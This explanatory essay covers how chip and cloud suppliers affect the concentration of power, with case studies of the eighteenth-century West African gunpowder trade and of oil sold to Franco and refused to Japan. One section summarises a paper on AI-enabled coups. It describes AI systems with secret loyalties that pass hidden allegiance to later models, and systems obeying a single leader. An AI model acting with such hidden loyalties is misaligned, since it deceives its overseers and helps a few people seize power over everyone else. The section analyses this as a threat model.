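# How Chip and Cloud Suppliers That Do Not Control Downstream Use Affect the Concentration of Power

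## What a supplier of computing controls and what it does not

Building and running an AI system takes large amounts of compute, the computing capacity of thousands of specialised processors (AI chips) working together in data centres. Most organisations that need compute get it from a supplier. They can buy chips, most often from the American company Nvidia, or rent the use of machines in the data centres of a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The supplier normally does not direct downstream use, meaning what the customer, or the customer's own customers, do with the compute.

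Suppose an interior ministry rents several thousand AI chips from a cloud provider, uses them to read the opposition's private messages, and uses what it learns to help the government win every later election. The provider bills the ministry but does not direct the surveillance. Power concentration means that a few people hold a growing share of economic, political or military power, with fewer checks on them. Because this is an outcome, a supplier can contribute to it without planning or monitoring it. How much the provider contributed depends on whether the ministry could have found the same compute elsewhere, and on how far the provider could refuse service, set its price, interrupt it or see how it was used.

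### The supply chain and its narrow points

How easily a buyer can find another supplier varies a great deal across the stages of the supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured each stage with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each supplier's percentage share of the market and adds up the results. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

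ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes the machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon, so this kind of lithography scores the full 10,000 on the concentration index. Its two older rivals, Nikon and Canon, have not brought the necessary extreme-ultraviolet technology to market, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. The machines go to a handful of chipmakers, of which Taiwan's TSMC is by far the largest. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4 percent. Those shares cover all types of chip, and for the most advanced ones the OECD puts TSMC's share at 90 percent, based on 2024 data. TSMC also does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins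 an AI processor to its memory (index 8,100). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only makers of the memory itself (index 4,174).

TSMC makes chips that other companies design. According to the OECD, Nvidia has over 80 percent of the market for the graphics processors that most AI runs on. Akimitsu, using analysts' estimates, puts one firm's share of all AI chips at about 86 percent. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, but have mostly offered them only through their own clouds.

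The cloud market is less concentrated than chip design. The three largest cloud providers together hold 63 percent of cloud infrastructure, and the index drops to 1,410. That count covers all cloud computing, so it is only a rough guide to who rents out AI chips. Oracle and the neoclouds, cloud providers such as CoreWeave that specialise in AI chips, have smaller shares. AI developers, the companies that train models, appear even less concentrated. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, no provider had a fifth of the usage in July 2026, and the index was near 1,150, though one routing service is a poor sample of the world's AI use. But when the most capable models are grouped by their makers' country, the index passes 5,500 in the partial count for 2026, because nearly all the makers are American or Chinese.

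The final users are ministries, armies, firms and private individuals. Akimitsu's index does not cover them, although a concentration of power would appear among them.

The suppliers that are hardest to replace are also the farthest from how the chips are used. If ASML stopped selling, no chipmaker could equip a new factory for the most advanced chips, yet ASML has no way of knowing what any AI model does. A cloud provider deals directly with customers but is easier to replace because it has competitors. A chokepoint is a stage with so few suppliers that a refusal there stops everyone after it. Lithography, advanced fabrication and packaging are chokepoints, and chip design comes close. The cloud as a whole is not a chokepoint, though a customer already using one provider may find switching slow and expensive.

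A supplier that owns part of a customer has a reason to care which customers succeed, even if it never looks at what they do. Amazon invested a further $4 billion in the AI developer Anthropic in November 2024, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud its primary training partner. ASML holds a stake in the French developer Mistral. Google trains its own models on its own machines.

### Four kinds of control

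A supplier may control which buyers it serves, on what terms, and whether supply continues. It may also be able to see or forbid particular uses. A company can truthfully say it does not control what its customers do with its products even if it chooses those customers, sets their prices and delivery dates, and can cut them off. How much of each kind of control a supplier has depends largely on whether it sells chips or rents them out.

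| | Selling chips | Renting out computing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing buyers | Before shipment; a buyer may then resell the chips or rent them out | At sign-up and at any time after |
| Setting terms | Price, quantity and place in the queue, at each sale | Price, credits and reserved capacity, at each renewal |
| Continuing or stopping supply | Can withhold the next order and support; delivered chips keep working | Can end access to everything at once |
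| Seeing or forbidding uses | Very little after delivery | Can see how much computing a customer uses and roughly what kind; can ban uses by contract |

A chip seller's refusal to sell takes effect slowly, because the buyer keeps the chips it has and falls behind only as better ones appear, which now happens every year or two. A cloud provider can act faster, cutting off all the computing a customer rents from it in an afternoon.

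*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what a cloud provider can learn about a customer's use of its computers without opening the customer's files. The provider has at least billing information and basic technical data on how its hardware is running. From these it can probably tell a large training run from inference (running a finished model) and calculate how much compute each job uses. Without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot tell what data the customer trains on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. The provider in the example could therefore notice that the ministry was training something large, but not that the product read the opposition's mail. The paper still argues that providers can see enough to justify legal duties to keep records, verify customers and restrict those who break the rules, though it concedes that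 customers may learn to disguise their workloads.

If the customer is an AI developer with customers of its own, the provider sees the developer's computing, but only the developer sees what people ask the model to do.

### Three routes from supply to concentration

The simplest way supply can concentrate power is by strengthening the buyer against people or rivals who lack the same goods, as the ministry's rented chips strengthen it against an opposition that has none. A supplier can cause this just by selling, without controlling anything. But the effect depends on others lacking the goods. If newspapers, courts and opposition parties rent the same computing on the same terms, one more sale to the ministry may change the balance of power only a little.

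A supplier can also favor one buyer over another by serving it first, on better terms, or exclusively. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes a common commercial case, in which the owner of a cloud platform reserves scarce processors for itself while newer developers depend on the same platform. Economists call it foreclosure when refusal or worse terms shut a firm out of the market in which it sells. Scarcity matters because a buyer refused by one provider can turn to another only if that provider has spare chips. Marciniak acknowledges that rented cloud capacity also makes it easier for newcomers to enter, so a cloud provider that serves everyone may be spreading power.

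Another route is leverage over the buyer, whose dependence lets the supplier, or the supplier's home government, make demands. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. Akimitsu shows that gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost that even a steep price rise barely changes it. The danger for a buyer is getting no gallium at all. Leverage requires the power to stop supply and a buyer who cannot quickly find a substitute. Like the other two routes, it does not require any knowledge of what the buyer is doing.

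### Where compute would enter a coup

The extreme case of concentrated power is the seizure of a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how one person or a small group could seize a state using AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking. This AI would have to be far more capable than the systems that existed in April 2025, when the paper was written. Even dictators have long needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. The paper describes three developments that could remove this check on rulers.

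One is singular loyalty, where AI systems replace those people and openly obey a single leader. Davidson and colleagues imagine makers of military robots training them to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. Another is secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve its institution but works for someone else, most likely the head of the company that built it. That person could have each generation of systems build the same loyalty into the next, until the army uses one of them. The last is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable systems and so outmatch everyone else, even if the army has no robots.

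Davidson and colleagues treat heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the main actors. Suppliers of compute, who are not on that list, would matter mainly through exclusive access, because the amount of compute determines the size of an AI workforce. The paper uses an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which at realistic rates of use perform about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, those chips could run between one million and ten billion AI workers. That range is too wide to plan with, but anywhere within it, halving the number of chips halves the workforce.

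Whoever allocates the chips therefore has some influence over how far ahead the leading project gets. Davidson and colleagues note that a frontrunner could extend a temporary lead by buying more chips, and that a government might merge AI projects partly to pool their compute. A supplier could decline the frontrunner's extra order or keep its rivals supplied. After a merger, it would face a single state-backed customer that would be much harder to refuse. A supplier has little influence inside a project, where executives divide up the compute and the AI systems' loyalties come from training and rules of command that a chip seller never sees. A cloud provider might at best report that an unexpectedly large job was running.

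Davidson and colleagues count independent suppliers as a protection. They would discourage AI companies from designing chips in-house and support a compute supply chain spread over several countries, so that more parties have a say in what gets built. But a supplier that can block a would-be usurper can also favour one.

The scenario deserves more weight if the number of leading AI projects shrinks. The paper that describes it predicts this will happen because costs at the frontier keep rising. But the paper also reports that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, so followers can catch up within a year or two. The July 2026 usage shares are spread across companies and show no shrinkage yet, but they are weak evidence because exclusive access would begin with models that a company keeps to itself.

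### The state with authority over the supplier

Governments can also use a supplier's position. Farrell and Newman (2019) called this weaponized interdependence, which Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines in terms of the bargaining advantage an actor gets from its place in a network. The global networks that carry money, information and goods tend to develop a few hubs that nearly everyone has to use. A state with authority over a hub can order it to cut off an adversary, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. The state can also require the hub to hand over information it gathers from the traffic, which they call the panopticon effect.

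To use a company to watch other countries or shut them out, a state needs jurisdiction over the company and domestic institutions that can compel it. The article's two cases differ on the second condition. The United States and its allies could do both through the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could extract information from the companies at the hubs, but it had no institutions for making them shut other countries out.

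With compute, the effects a government can use depend on whether the supplier sells chips or rents out computing. A chip seller is useful for the chokepoint effect but nearly useless for the panopticon effect, because it learns so little after delivery. A cloud provider can serve for both. Neither supplier needs to control how its customers use the compute. The government uses the supplier's control over who can buy and whether supply continues, by requiring a licence before a sale, as the United States has done for advanced AI chips since 2022. The resulting power belongs to the government, and the supplier may simply lose the business.

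No single government has clear jurisdiction over the whole chain. ASML is subject to Dutch law, TSMC to Taiwanese law, and Nvidia and the three largest cloud providers to US law, so a complete cut-off requires allies to agree, much as it did with bank messaging. An older objection comes from the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected networks to develop several hubs and lopsided dependence to fade as the gaps filled. China's market for AI chips gives their view some support. The OECD cites an estimate for 2025 that gives Huawei 28 percent of that market and Nvidia 54 percent. But ASML is still the only seller of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines.

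## Guns and gunpowder sold to West African states in the eighteenth century

In the eighteenth century, Dutch, English, French, Portuguese and Danish traders all sold muskets and gunpowder along the coast of West Africa, so none of them held a chokepoint like ASML's. They also rarely had any say in what buyers did with the weapons inland. If supply could concentrate power only through a chokepoint, this trade should not have concentrated power at all.

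Radburn (2023), in *The British Gunpowder Industry and the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, used customs ledgers to measure the British part of the trade. English ships took 54,000 pounds of gunpowder to Africa in 1698. In the thirty years before Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, they took about a million pounds of gunpowder a year. By then they also carried about 200,000 guns a year. The traders exchanged the guns and powder, along with cloth, iron, rum and other goods, for captives, whom they sold in the Americas.

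Slave traders bought the people whom raiders caught, so they were paying for one particular use of the goods they sold, even though they did not command the raids. The mills that made the gunpowder were less directly involved. John Wakefield, a Quaker businessman, kept out of the slave trade itself, perhaps for religious reasons. But he set up a mill at Sedgwick, in north-west England, that supplied Liverpool's slave traders, and he eventually owned all of it.

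### How guns and captives could feed each other

Historians have long argued over whether the guns caused the raids. Those who think so describe a gun-slave cycle, in which a ruler sells captives for muskets and powder, uses the muskets to take more captives in the next raid, and sells those captives for more powder, which runs out with use and spoils in humid air. Flintlocks, which were replacing the less reliable matchlock by the 1680s, could shoot through shields that stopped arrows and through the undergrowth where people took cover. West African blacksmiths repaired guns, but there is no evidence that anyone in the region made them at the time, so every army depended on imports.

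The cycle then spreads to neighbouring states. A state that arms can profit by raiding an unarmed neighbour and can protect its people from an armed one. Each state therefore does better by arming, whatever its neighbour does, but both end up worse off than if neither had armed. Muskets cost money, and captives were the one export in great demand, so a state that wanted guns for defence had a reason to raid others. The economists Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn called this "raid or be raided" in 1974. The head of the Dutch trading posts on the Gold Coast (now Ghana) described a similar cycle in 1730, in which European guns had caused terrible wars, Europeans bought the prisoners at rising prices, and the profits set off new wars.

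Other historians reverse the causation, arguing that African rulers fought for territory or security, sold their prisoners as a by-product, and spent the proceeds on the best weapons available. Sales of guns and captives would rise together either way, so the long-run correlation between them does not show which account is right.

### Whatley's test of the cycle

The two accounts differ on timing. If guns helped to produce captives, an increase in guns should come before an increase in captives, since a raid and a march to the coast take time. Whatley (2017), in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, tested this with annual figures for 1699 to 1807. He took the number of captives who boarded British ships from the Transatlantic Slave Trade Database. From British customs records, he took the value of the goods exchanged for them, at fixed prices, and the value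 of the gunpowder exported to Africa. The customs records do not list guns separately, but Whatley argues that powder is the better measure anyway, because guns varied in type and lasted for years, while powder was fairly uniform and spoiled over time.

He used an error-correction model, a method for series that wander over time but tend to keep a stable relation to each other. It first estimates that usual relation, for instance how much powder normally went with a given number of captives. For each year it then measures the gap between the actual figures and the usual relation, and estimates how each series moves in the following year:

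*change in captives exported = α × last year's gap + effects of changes in the previous four years + chance*

If α is positive when powder is above its usual level, extra powder tends to precede extra captives.

In Whatley's first workable version, α was 0.12, but an estimate at least that far from zero would turn up about one time in five if powder had no effect. He thought the result was noisy because African raiders used some British powder to catch people whom they sold to the French or Portuguese, and some French or Portuguese powder to catch people whom they sold to the British. He therefore gave more weight to powder in years when British traders dominated the ports where they bought most of their captives. With that adjustment, α rose to 0.15, and an estimate at least that far from zero would turn up only about one time in nineteen if powder had no effect. An α of 0.15 means that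 if powder was 10 percent above its usual level, exports of captives grew by about 1.5 percent more the next year.

The evidence that exporting captives led to more gunpowder imports is much firmer. When exports of captives grew by 10 percent, powder shipments grew by nearly 9 percent more the following year and kept rising for a year or two after that. But sceptics of the cycle would expect this too, since they agree that rulers spent the proceeds from selling captives on arms. The case for the cycle therefore depends on the weaker evidence that gunpowder imports increased exports of captives.

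Whatley tried to strengthen the gunpowder result in two ways. The people who sold captives also bought most of the imported goods, so extra imports of any kind might have preceded extra captives. To check this, he reran the model 17 times, each time replacing gunpowder with a different category of goods. Most categories, including salt, tobacco and beads, showed no such effect. Wrought iron did, which fits his argument because the scholars who compiled the trade figures suspected that this category contained the missing guns. However, glass and miscellaneous manufactures also showed the effect, and they met a stricter statistical standard than gunpowder did. A residual group of textiles showed it in the adjusted version of the model. One or two false positives are unsurprising in 17 tests, but Whatley's claim that the gunpowder result is robust to these tests is too strong.

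The second check is better because it uses changes in the supply of powder that Britain's wars caused, for reasons unconnected with Africa. The government was the main buyer of powder in Britain, so mills expanded in wartime and stood partly idle when peace came, and they could then make powder for Africa cheaply. Whatley measured this spare capacity by how far government spending on munitions had fallen below its previous peak, and used only the part of the powder trade that spare capacity predicted. On this estimate, a 10 percent increase in powder raised the next year's exports of captives by 1.8 to 1.9 percent, which is close to the first model's figure and less likely to be due to chance. However, spare capacity predicts powder shipments only moderately well. The usual measure of its strength, the F-statistic, is 7.2, or 3.8 in the adjusted version, and economists commonly want about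 10. Peace also revived Atlantic trade in general, which could have raised exports of captives even if powder had no effect. Whatley partly addresses this by holding the total value of cargo constant.

A 1 percent increase in gunpowder appears to have raised exports of captives by an average of about half of one percent over five years. Whatley gives the figure as 50 percent, but this cannot be meant literally, because his simpler regressions give five-year effects of 0.36 to 0.40 percent and he calls these similar in size. Even half of one percent is a substantial effect, given that powder shipments grew many times over during the century. An earlier version of the study, *The Gun-Slave Cycle in the 18th Century British Slave Trade* (Whatley 2014), found the cycle only in the first half of the century, so the dates depend on how he set up the model.

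Taken together, the tests make it more likely than not that imported gunpowder increased the number of people captured. They do not identify which states captured them, because the customs records do not show where in Africa the powder went. Histories of particular states are needed to determine whether power became concentrated.

### Which states gained

In the late seventeenth century the kingdom of Denkyira was expanding behind the Gold Coast, trading gold and prisoners of war for guns. Several inland clans united as Asante to resist it and defeated it in 1701. According to the histories that Whatley draws on, Asante's victory owed much to getting firearms and keeping them from Denkyira. By 1750 Asante claimed most of what is now Ghana, and it controlled its northern territories partly by forbidding anyone to send arms there. Further east, Dahomey dominated its region by about 1730 with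 a large standing army that carried guns. It too depended on selling captives and on controlling who else could buy weapons.

European traders competed with one another on the coast, so buyers there had a choice of sellers. Buyers several hundred miles inland had to get guns through whoever controlled the road. Asante controlled the supply to the north in this way, although no one controlled the supply by sea. Futa Jallon, a state in the highlands behind Sierra Leone, faced a similar barrier. In 1794 guns were still rare there, although its leaders were ready to sell large numbers of people to get them. Nearly all of the neighbouring Susu, who were closer to the coast, had guns.

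Arms did not produce a dominant state everywhere. No large kingdom ruled the Bight of Biafra, in what is now south-eastern Nigeria, where the British bought many captives and exports rose steeply from about 1740. The Aro, a network of traders with access to armed men, used force to expand into the densely populated Igbo country. The historian David Northrup argued that most of the guns imported into the region went to ordinary people, who used them for hunting, self-defence and funerals. More recent work by Ugo Nwokeji gives Aro violence a much larger role. Even if Northrup is right about who owned the guns, the Aro could still have gained at the expense of villages that had fewer guns or were less organised.

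The guns spread power in some places and centralised it in others, apparently depending on geography and organisation. Whatley's statistics fit the famous kingdoms least well, because British traders did not dominate the Gold Coast and were never major buyers in Dahomey's region. The claim that guns built those two states therefore rests mainly on the narrative histories.

Sceptics have reasons to doubt that the guns had such a large effect, one being that many were of poor quality. Radburn describes cheap "trade guns" whose barrels could burst if loaded with fine powder, and one manufacturer admitted that the powder made for Africa lacked strength. But African buyers had asked for coarse powder because it kept better in the damp, and the mills adjusted their product accordingly. The guns' poor quality limited their use to an army, though it mattered less in a raid on people who had no guns.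 Guns were also useful for defence, especially behind walls, and for hunting elephants.

A deeper objection is that the wars had causes other than the gun trade. The historian John Thornton thought that African demand for guns grew because states were building larger armies for internal reasons, and that the supply of weapons did not cause more war. A king of Asante, whose words a British envoy published in 1824, said, "I cannot make war to catch slaves in the Bush, like a thief." He explained that he fought kings who had insulted him, and took their gold and people when he won. He may have described his motives accurately, but the cycle could still have operated, because the trade rewarded rulers who fought often, whatever their reasons. A ruler who fought for prestige needed guns, and if he paid for them with captives, each victory financed the next war.

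Trade statistics cannot settle the dispute because they do not record motives or who fired the guns. They are also an incomplete count of the weapons. British slave ships also picked up Dutch powder on the Isle of Man, at least 4,650 barrels between 1718 and 1764 according to Radburn, and British customs officers did not record any goods loaded there.

### Why one seller's refusal would have changed little

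The sellers faced a dilemma much like their customers'. A merchant who refused to sell gunpowder would have lost business to a competitor, and the raiders would still have had their powder. Each merchant therefore had a reason to sell, whatever he thought of the consequences, and together their sales sustained wars that none of them had planned. Whatley likewise argues that competition is enough to explain the cycle, against those who read it as a European conspiracy.

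The Catholic Church at first forbade the sale of firearms to non-Christians, which restrained the Portuguese. The Protestant Dutch then began selling guns in large numbers, the English followed, and the Portuguese joined in for fear of losing their trade. English law later gave the Royal African Company a monopoly of England's trade with West Africa. A monopolist might have limited sales, but the company's agents had many rivals. Their letters, published in Fontes Historiae Africanae's *The English in West Africa 1685 1688 Part 2* (2024), discuss these rivals at length, including English "interlopers" who broke the monopoly.

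The profits help explain why replacements were so easy to find. According to Kea (1971), *Firearms and warfare on the Gold and Slave Coasts*, 200 muskets cost £130 to make in 1787 and sold for £300 on the African coast. The powder mills competed just as hard. Radburn counts eleven firms selling powder in Liverpool by the end of the century. A price war that began in 1801 drove most of the London and Bristol makers out of that market, and three northern mills then supplied more than 80 percent of it. One of them added another mill in 1803 to keep up with demand.

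A government could do more than a firm, because it could stop all its own sellers at once. In April 1756, at the start of the Seven Years' War, Parliament prohibited private exports of arms and gunpowder to keep them for British forces. Loaded ships waited in the Thames, and Liverpool merchants told the government that they could not trade with Africa without powder and arms. By October ministers had agreed to let them export what the trade needed. The following year, while restrictions on moving powder were still in force, four Liverpool merchants built their own powder mill.

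Even a lasting British ban would have left much of the supply in place. The historian Joseph Inikori estimated that Britain shipped 150,000 to 200,000 guns a year by the end of the century, out of 300,000 to 400,000 from all of Europe. Another estimate puts the European total at only 200,000 in the 1780s, which would make Britain's share larger and a British ban more effective. To cut off the supply, the Dutch, French and Portuguese would have had to stop selling too, and each would have gained customers by continuing to sell after the others stopped.

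## Oil sold to Franco and refused to Japan, 1936 to 1941

Like the gunpowder trade, the oil trade of the 1930s had several sellers, so an army with money could usually find fuel. But Franco's rebels had almost no money, and Japan paid for its oil in dollars that the United States could freeze, so both depended largely on someone else's decision about payment to get oil.

### Texaco changes sides

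In 1936 a group of army officers, soon led by General Francisco Franco, revolted against the elected government of the Spanish Republic. A year earlier the Republic had made the American company Texaco its main oil supplier. Texaco's chief executive, Torkild Rieber, admired Hitler and preferred dealing with dictators. Adam Hochschild's *The Untold Story of the Texaco Oil Tycoon Who Loved Fascism* describes how Rieber moved Texaco to Franco's side, the Nationalists. It draws partly on documents that the Spanish scholar Guillem Martínez Molinos found in the archives of the Nationalists' oil monopoly.

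Rieber first sent the Nationalists a tanker of supplies from Bordeaux. When their officials explained they were short of cash, he telegraphed back, "Don't worry about payments." He then visited their headquarters at Burgos, where he agreed to stop selling to the Republic and promised Franco all the oil he needed. Texaco sold the Nationalists at least $20 million worth of oil during the war, which ended in 1939. Its tankers made 225 trips to Spain, and ships it chartered made another 156.

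US neutrality law made it illegal to carry oil to a country at war in American ships, or to supply that country on credit. Both rules were serious obstacles for the Nationalists, because they had no tankers and the Republic held Spain's gold. Texaco broke both rules. Its captains left Texas with papers for Antwerp, Rotterdam or Amsterdam, then opened sealed orders at sea that sent them to Nationalist ports. Texaco nominally gave the Nationalists 90 days' credit, which was already generous for the oil business, but a Nationalist official later said they had paid what they could when they could. Martínez Molinos found that Texaco also charged the Nationalists as if they had transported the oil themselves, so they got the shipping free. Hochschild told Public Radio Tulsa that, as far as he could tell, Rieber never disclosed the discount to his shareholders or board.

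American customs agents soon discovered the diverted tankers, and the FBI questioned Rieber. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to stay out of the Spanish war and was wary even of prosecuting Texaco. The company eventually paid a $22,000 fine, about a tenth of one percent of its sales to Franco, for giving credit to a government at war. Rieber chose which side to supply, but he could keep supplying it only because Roosevelt's government did so little to stop him.

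### Reports on the Republic's tankers

Texaco also had offices and agents in ports around the world, and Rieber had them report on tankers heading for the Republic. William Brewster, in the Paris office, gathered the reports from London, Istanbul, Marseille and elsewhere and passed them to the Nationalists. The reports often gave a ship's cargo and the price paid for it, which helped the Nationalists estimate the Republic's supplies and finances. According to Corporate Knights, Texaco relayed more than 50 of these messages. Texaco was using its place in a trading network to watch a former customer, a small private version of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

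In July 1937 Brewster reported that the tanker *Campoamor* was waiting near Bordeaux with 10,000 tons of aviation fuel for the Republic. The crew had repainted the ship and planned to sail under a British flag. He added that many of the crew went ashore almost every evening. Four days later, while many of them were at a dance, armed Nationalists boarded the ship and sailed it to a port that Franco held.

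It is less clear how often the reports led to attacks. The Nationalists and their allies sank, captured or damaged at least 29 tankers bound for the Republic, but in Democracy Now!'s *Fueling Fascism*, Hochschild ties only one or two directly to Texaco's information. Corporate Knights attributes at least two sinkings to the reports. Insurance rates for tankers in the Mediterranean quadrupled in the summer of 1937, which also hurt the Republic, but Italian submarines and Franco's own ships and aircraft were already hunting there and would have been dangerous without Texaco's help.

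### What Franco could have bought elsewhere

Germany and Italy supplied Franco with aircraft, tanks, artillery and submarines, and Italy also sent 80,000 troops. This help was much more visible than the oil, but it is hard to say which mattered more because the Nationalists needed both. The rival armies used more than 60 percent of all the oil that reached Spain. Germany and Italy could not supply the oil themselves because both imported it.

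Franco would therefore have needed another company. Oil was available, since other firms were shipping it to the Republic and Texaco bought products for the Nationalists when it did not stock them itself. Paying for it would have been harder. Germany took copper, iron ore and pyrites in exchange for its weapons, according to the Publishers Weekly review of Hochschild's *Spain in Our Hearts*. If Franco had sold those minerals for cash to buy oil, he would have had less to trade for arms. Another lender, perhaps one of his allies, might have financed the oil, but it would have been lending to a side that was short of money and might lose.

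José María Doussinague, an official in Franco's foreign ministry, is supposed to have said that the Nationalists could never have won without American petroleum, trucks and credit. The quotation appears in a polemical work, Ridenour's *Soviet Sides with Democratic Spanish Republic* (2018), and does not separate Texaco's contribution from that of other American firms. A more cautious conclusion is that losing Texaco would have made Franco's war slower and more expensive, and might have stopped him if it had happened in the first months. The Republic could replace Texaco more easily than Franco could because it had gold.

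Credit therefore mattered at least as much as the oil. A seller that finances its customer, as Nvidia now does with some AI companies, can keep the customer going when it would otherwise have to stop. The seller also gains an interest in the customer's success. Texaco could expect full payment only if Franco won, and he did. After Rieber lost his job in 1940 over revelations about his Nazi connections, Franco made him chief American buyer for Spain's state oil company.

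### Japan's dependence on American oil

Japan imported about 90 percent of its oil, and 75 to 80 percent of those imports came from the United States. The only other convenient source large enough to meet its needs was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, which produced 3 percent of the world's oil, compared with 63 percent for the United States. Japan had built up large reserves, but outsiders didn't know their size. The US naval attaché in Tokyo, whose report appears in *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024), had estimates from 6 million to 10.8 million tons and thought the higher one was closer to correct. One of his sources put Japan's consumption at about 5.9 million tons a year, including gasoline. At that rate, the reserves would have lasted between one year and 22 months.

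The United States had been restricting exports to Japan in stages because of Japan's war in China. In July 1940 it banned sales of high-octane aviation gasoline and some lubricants, and in September it banned sales of all scrap iron. But Japan could still buy large amounts of other oil. State Department officials noted that many applicants for export licences said the gasoline was for Japanese Army or Navy aircraft. They also found that exports of lubricating oil in 1940 were more than twice the usual pre-war amount.

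The US government had reasons to keep selling oil to Japan. *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs* explained that a complete cut-off might push Japan to attack British or Dutch possessions when the US armed forces were not ready to fight in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. Other oil-producing countries would not join an embargo unless the United States promised them military help. Continued sales gave the United States time to rearm, but they also supplied Japan's war in China.

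Roosevelt gave much the same explanation to the Japanese ambassador on 24 July 1941, as Japan was moving into southern Indochina. According to *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Welles)* (1941), he said that he had allowed the oil sales to avoid giving Japan a reason to seize the Dutch East Indies, but that Americans who were being asked to save gasoline could no longer understand the sales. He offered to seek an international guarantee of Indochina's neutrality, with Japanese access to its food and raw materials, if Japan withdrew. The ambassador replied that Japan would find it very hard to reverse course without losing face.

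### How a freeze became an embargo

Two days later Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. A Japanese buyer of American oil now needed an export licence for the oil and a Treasury licence to pay for it with frozen dollars. Roosevelt wanted to be able to increase or ease the pressure on Japan, and did not intend to stop all sales.

On 31 July Welles sent Roosevelt a plan that would have allowed Japan to buy lower-grade petroleum products up to the amounts of 1935–36 (*The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt*). The committee in charge of frozen funds would hold applications until the export authorities had set the new rules, and would then grant payment licences in line with them. Roosevelt approved the plan.

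The next day the government cancelled the existing licences for oil exports to Japan and most other countries outside the Americas and the British Empire. The order still allowed some products in pre-war quantities, although United Press Association's *Embargo on Oil* called it an embargo. The State Department had issued new export licences for Japan by 11 August, according to a note to Welles's *The Acting Secretary of State to Collectors of Customs* (1941). Each was valid only if the Treasury also licensed the payment.

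The payments never came through. On 7 August the Treasury Department (1941) was considering whether to let Japan use frozen money while it still had other dollars. Officials had some reason to think it did. According to Vandenbroeck, Japan had secretly built up $160 million at a bank agency in New York, enough for three years of oil, and had rushed to withdraw it after American examiners found it in 1940. But the question of other dollars also gave officials a way to delay every sale, because Japan could not use its frozen dollars until it had shown that it had no others.

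Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state who favoured a complete cut-off, dominated the three-person committee that handled the licences. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* describes how he ran it while Roosevelt and Welles were at a conference off Newfoundland and the secretary of state, Cordell Hull, was on holiday. Later in August a Japanese diplomat proposed to Acheson that the two countries exchange goods that buyers had already paid for. Acheson replied that he had no authority to agree even in principle. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Assistant Secretary of State (Acheson)* records that the Japanese goods held in America were thought to include some petroleum. Japan suggested other ways to pay, including bartering silk for oil, and Acheson rejected them all.

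Britain and the Dutch East Indies imposed freezes too, and Japan lost nearly 90 percent of its imported oil, according to EBSCO. The US freeze also disrupted Japan's trade with Latin America and Europe, which it settled in dollars in the United States. Texaco had kept Franco supplied by selling to him on credit. Japan had money and, for a time, valid export licences, but the US government blocked it from paying for the oil.

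### Who decided on the embargo

The historian Irvine Anderson thought the embargo came from bureaucratic confusion. Jonathan Utley blamed Acheson for imposing it on his own initiative. *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지* (안, 2024), a Korean study of how the freeze became an embargo, describes these as the standard explanations. In both, Roosevelt and his senior officials meant to let Japan keep buying some oil. Lehmann (2009) argues instead that the embargo was deliberate and followed from a long-standing American strategy towards Japan.

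The documents from July and August fit a limited embargo better than a total one, since setting quotas and issuing export licences makes little sense if the aim is to sell nothing. But Acheson did not create the delay alone, since Roosevelt had approved holding the applications for a time. When Roosevelt learned that no oil was going to Japan, he left the embargo in place, which made it his policy from then on, whatever he had intended in July.

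*Democracy, Deception, and Entry into War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2013) contains a debate over why he did so. Marc Trachtenberg argues that Roosevelt knowingly set a collision course with Japan to bring the United States into the war against Hitler, but rejects as baseless the claim that Roosevelt knew Pearl Harbor was coming. Part of his evidence for a deliberate collision course is that Roosevelt's closest adviser, Harry Hopkins, wrote on the evening of the attack that Japan had given them an opportunity. But Hopkins could have thought so even if no one had planned to provoke the attack. Dan Reiter replies that Roosevelt was trying to deter and coerce Japan. Roosevelt's warning to the ambassador shows that he understood the danger of a cut-off, but not that he wanted the war.

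### Whether the refusal restrained Japan or hastened its attack

Acheson believed that Japan was too weak to respond with war, because no rational leader there could expect to defeat the United States. In her memorandum, Bacon argued more carefully that Japan had become less likely, for the time being, to answer an embargo by promptly seizing the Dutch East Indies. She reasoned that four years of fighting in China had drained Japan and that, now that Germany had invaded the Soviet Union, Japan might face attack from every side if it started a war in the Pacific.

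Japan's leaders saw that their position was weak and would get worse. At a conference before the emperor on 6 September, the head of the planning board, Teiichi Suzuki, said that liquid fuel would run out by June or July 1942 even with strict controls on civilian use. Two months later, Prime Minister Hideki Tojo said that the military would have no petroleum in two years. The estimates differ widely, but either way Japan would have less fuel to fight with the longer it waited. According to the Japanese archive centre JACAR, the Army came to fear that the country would run out of resources. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, 19 weeks after the freeze.

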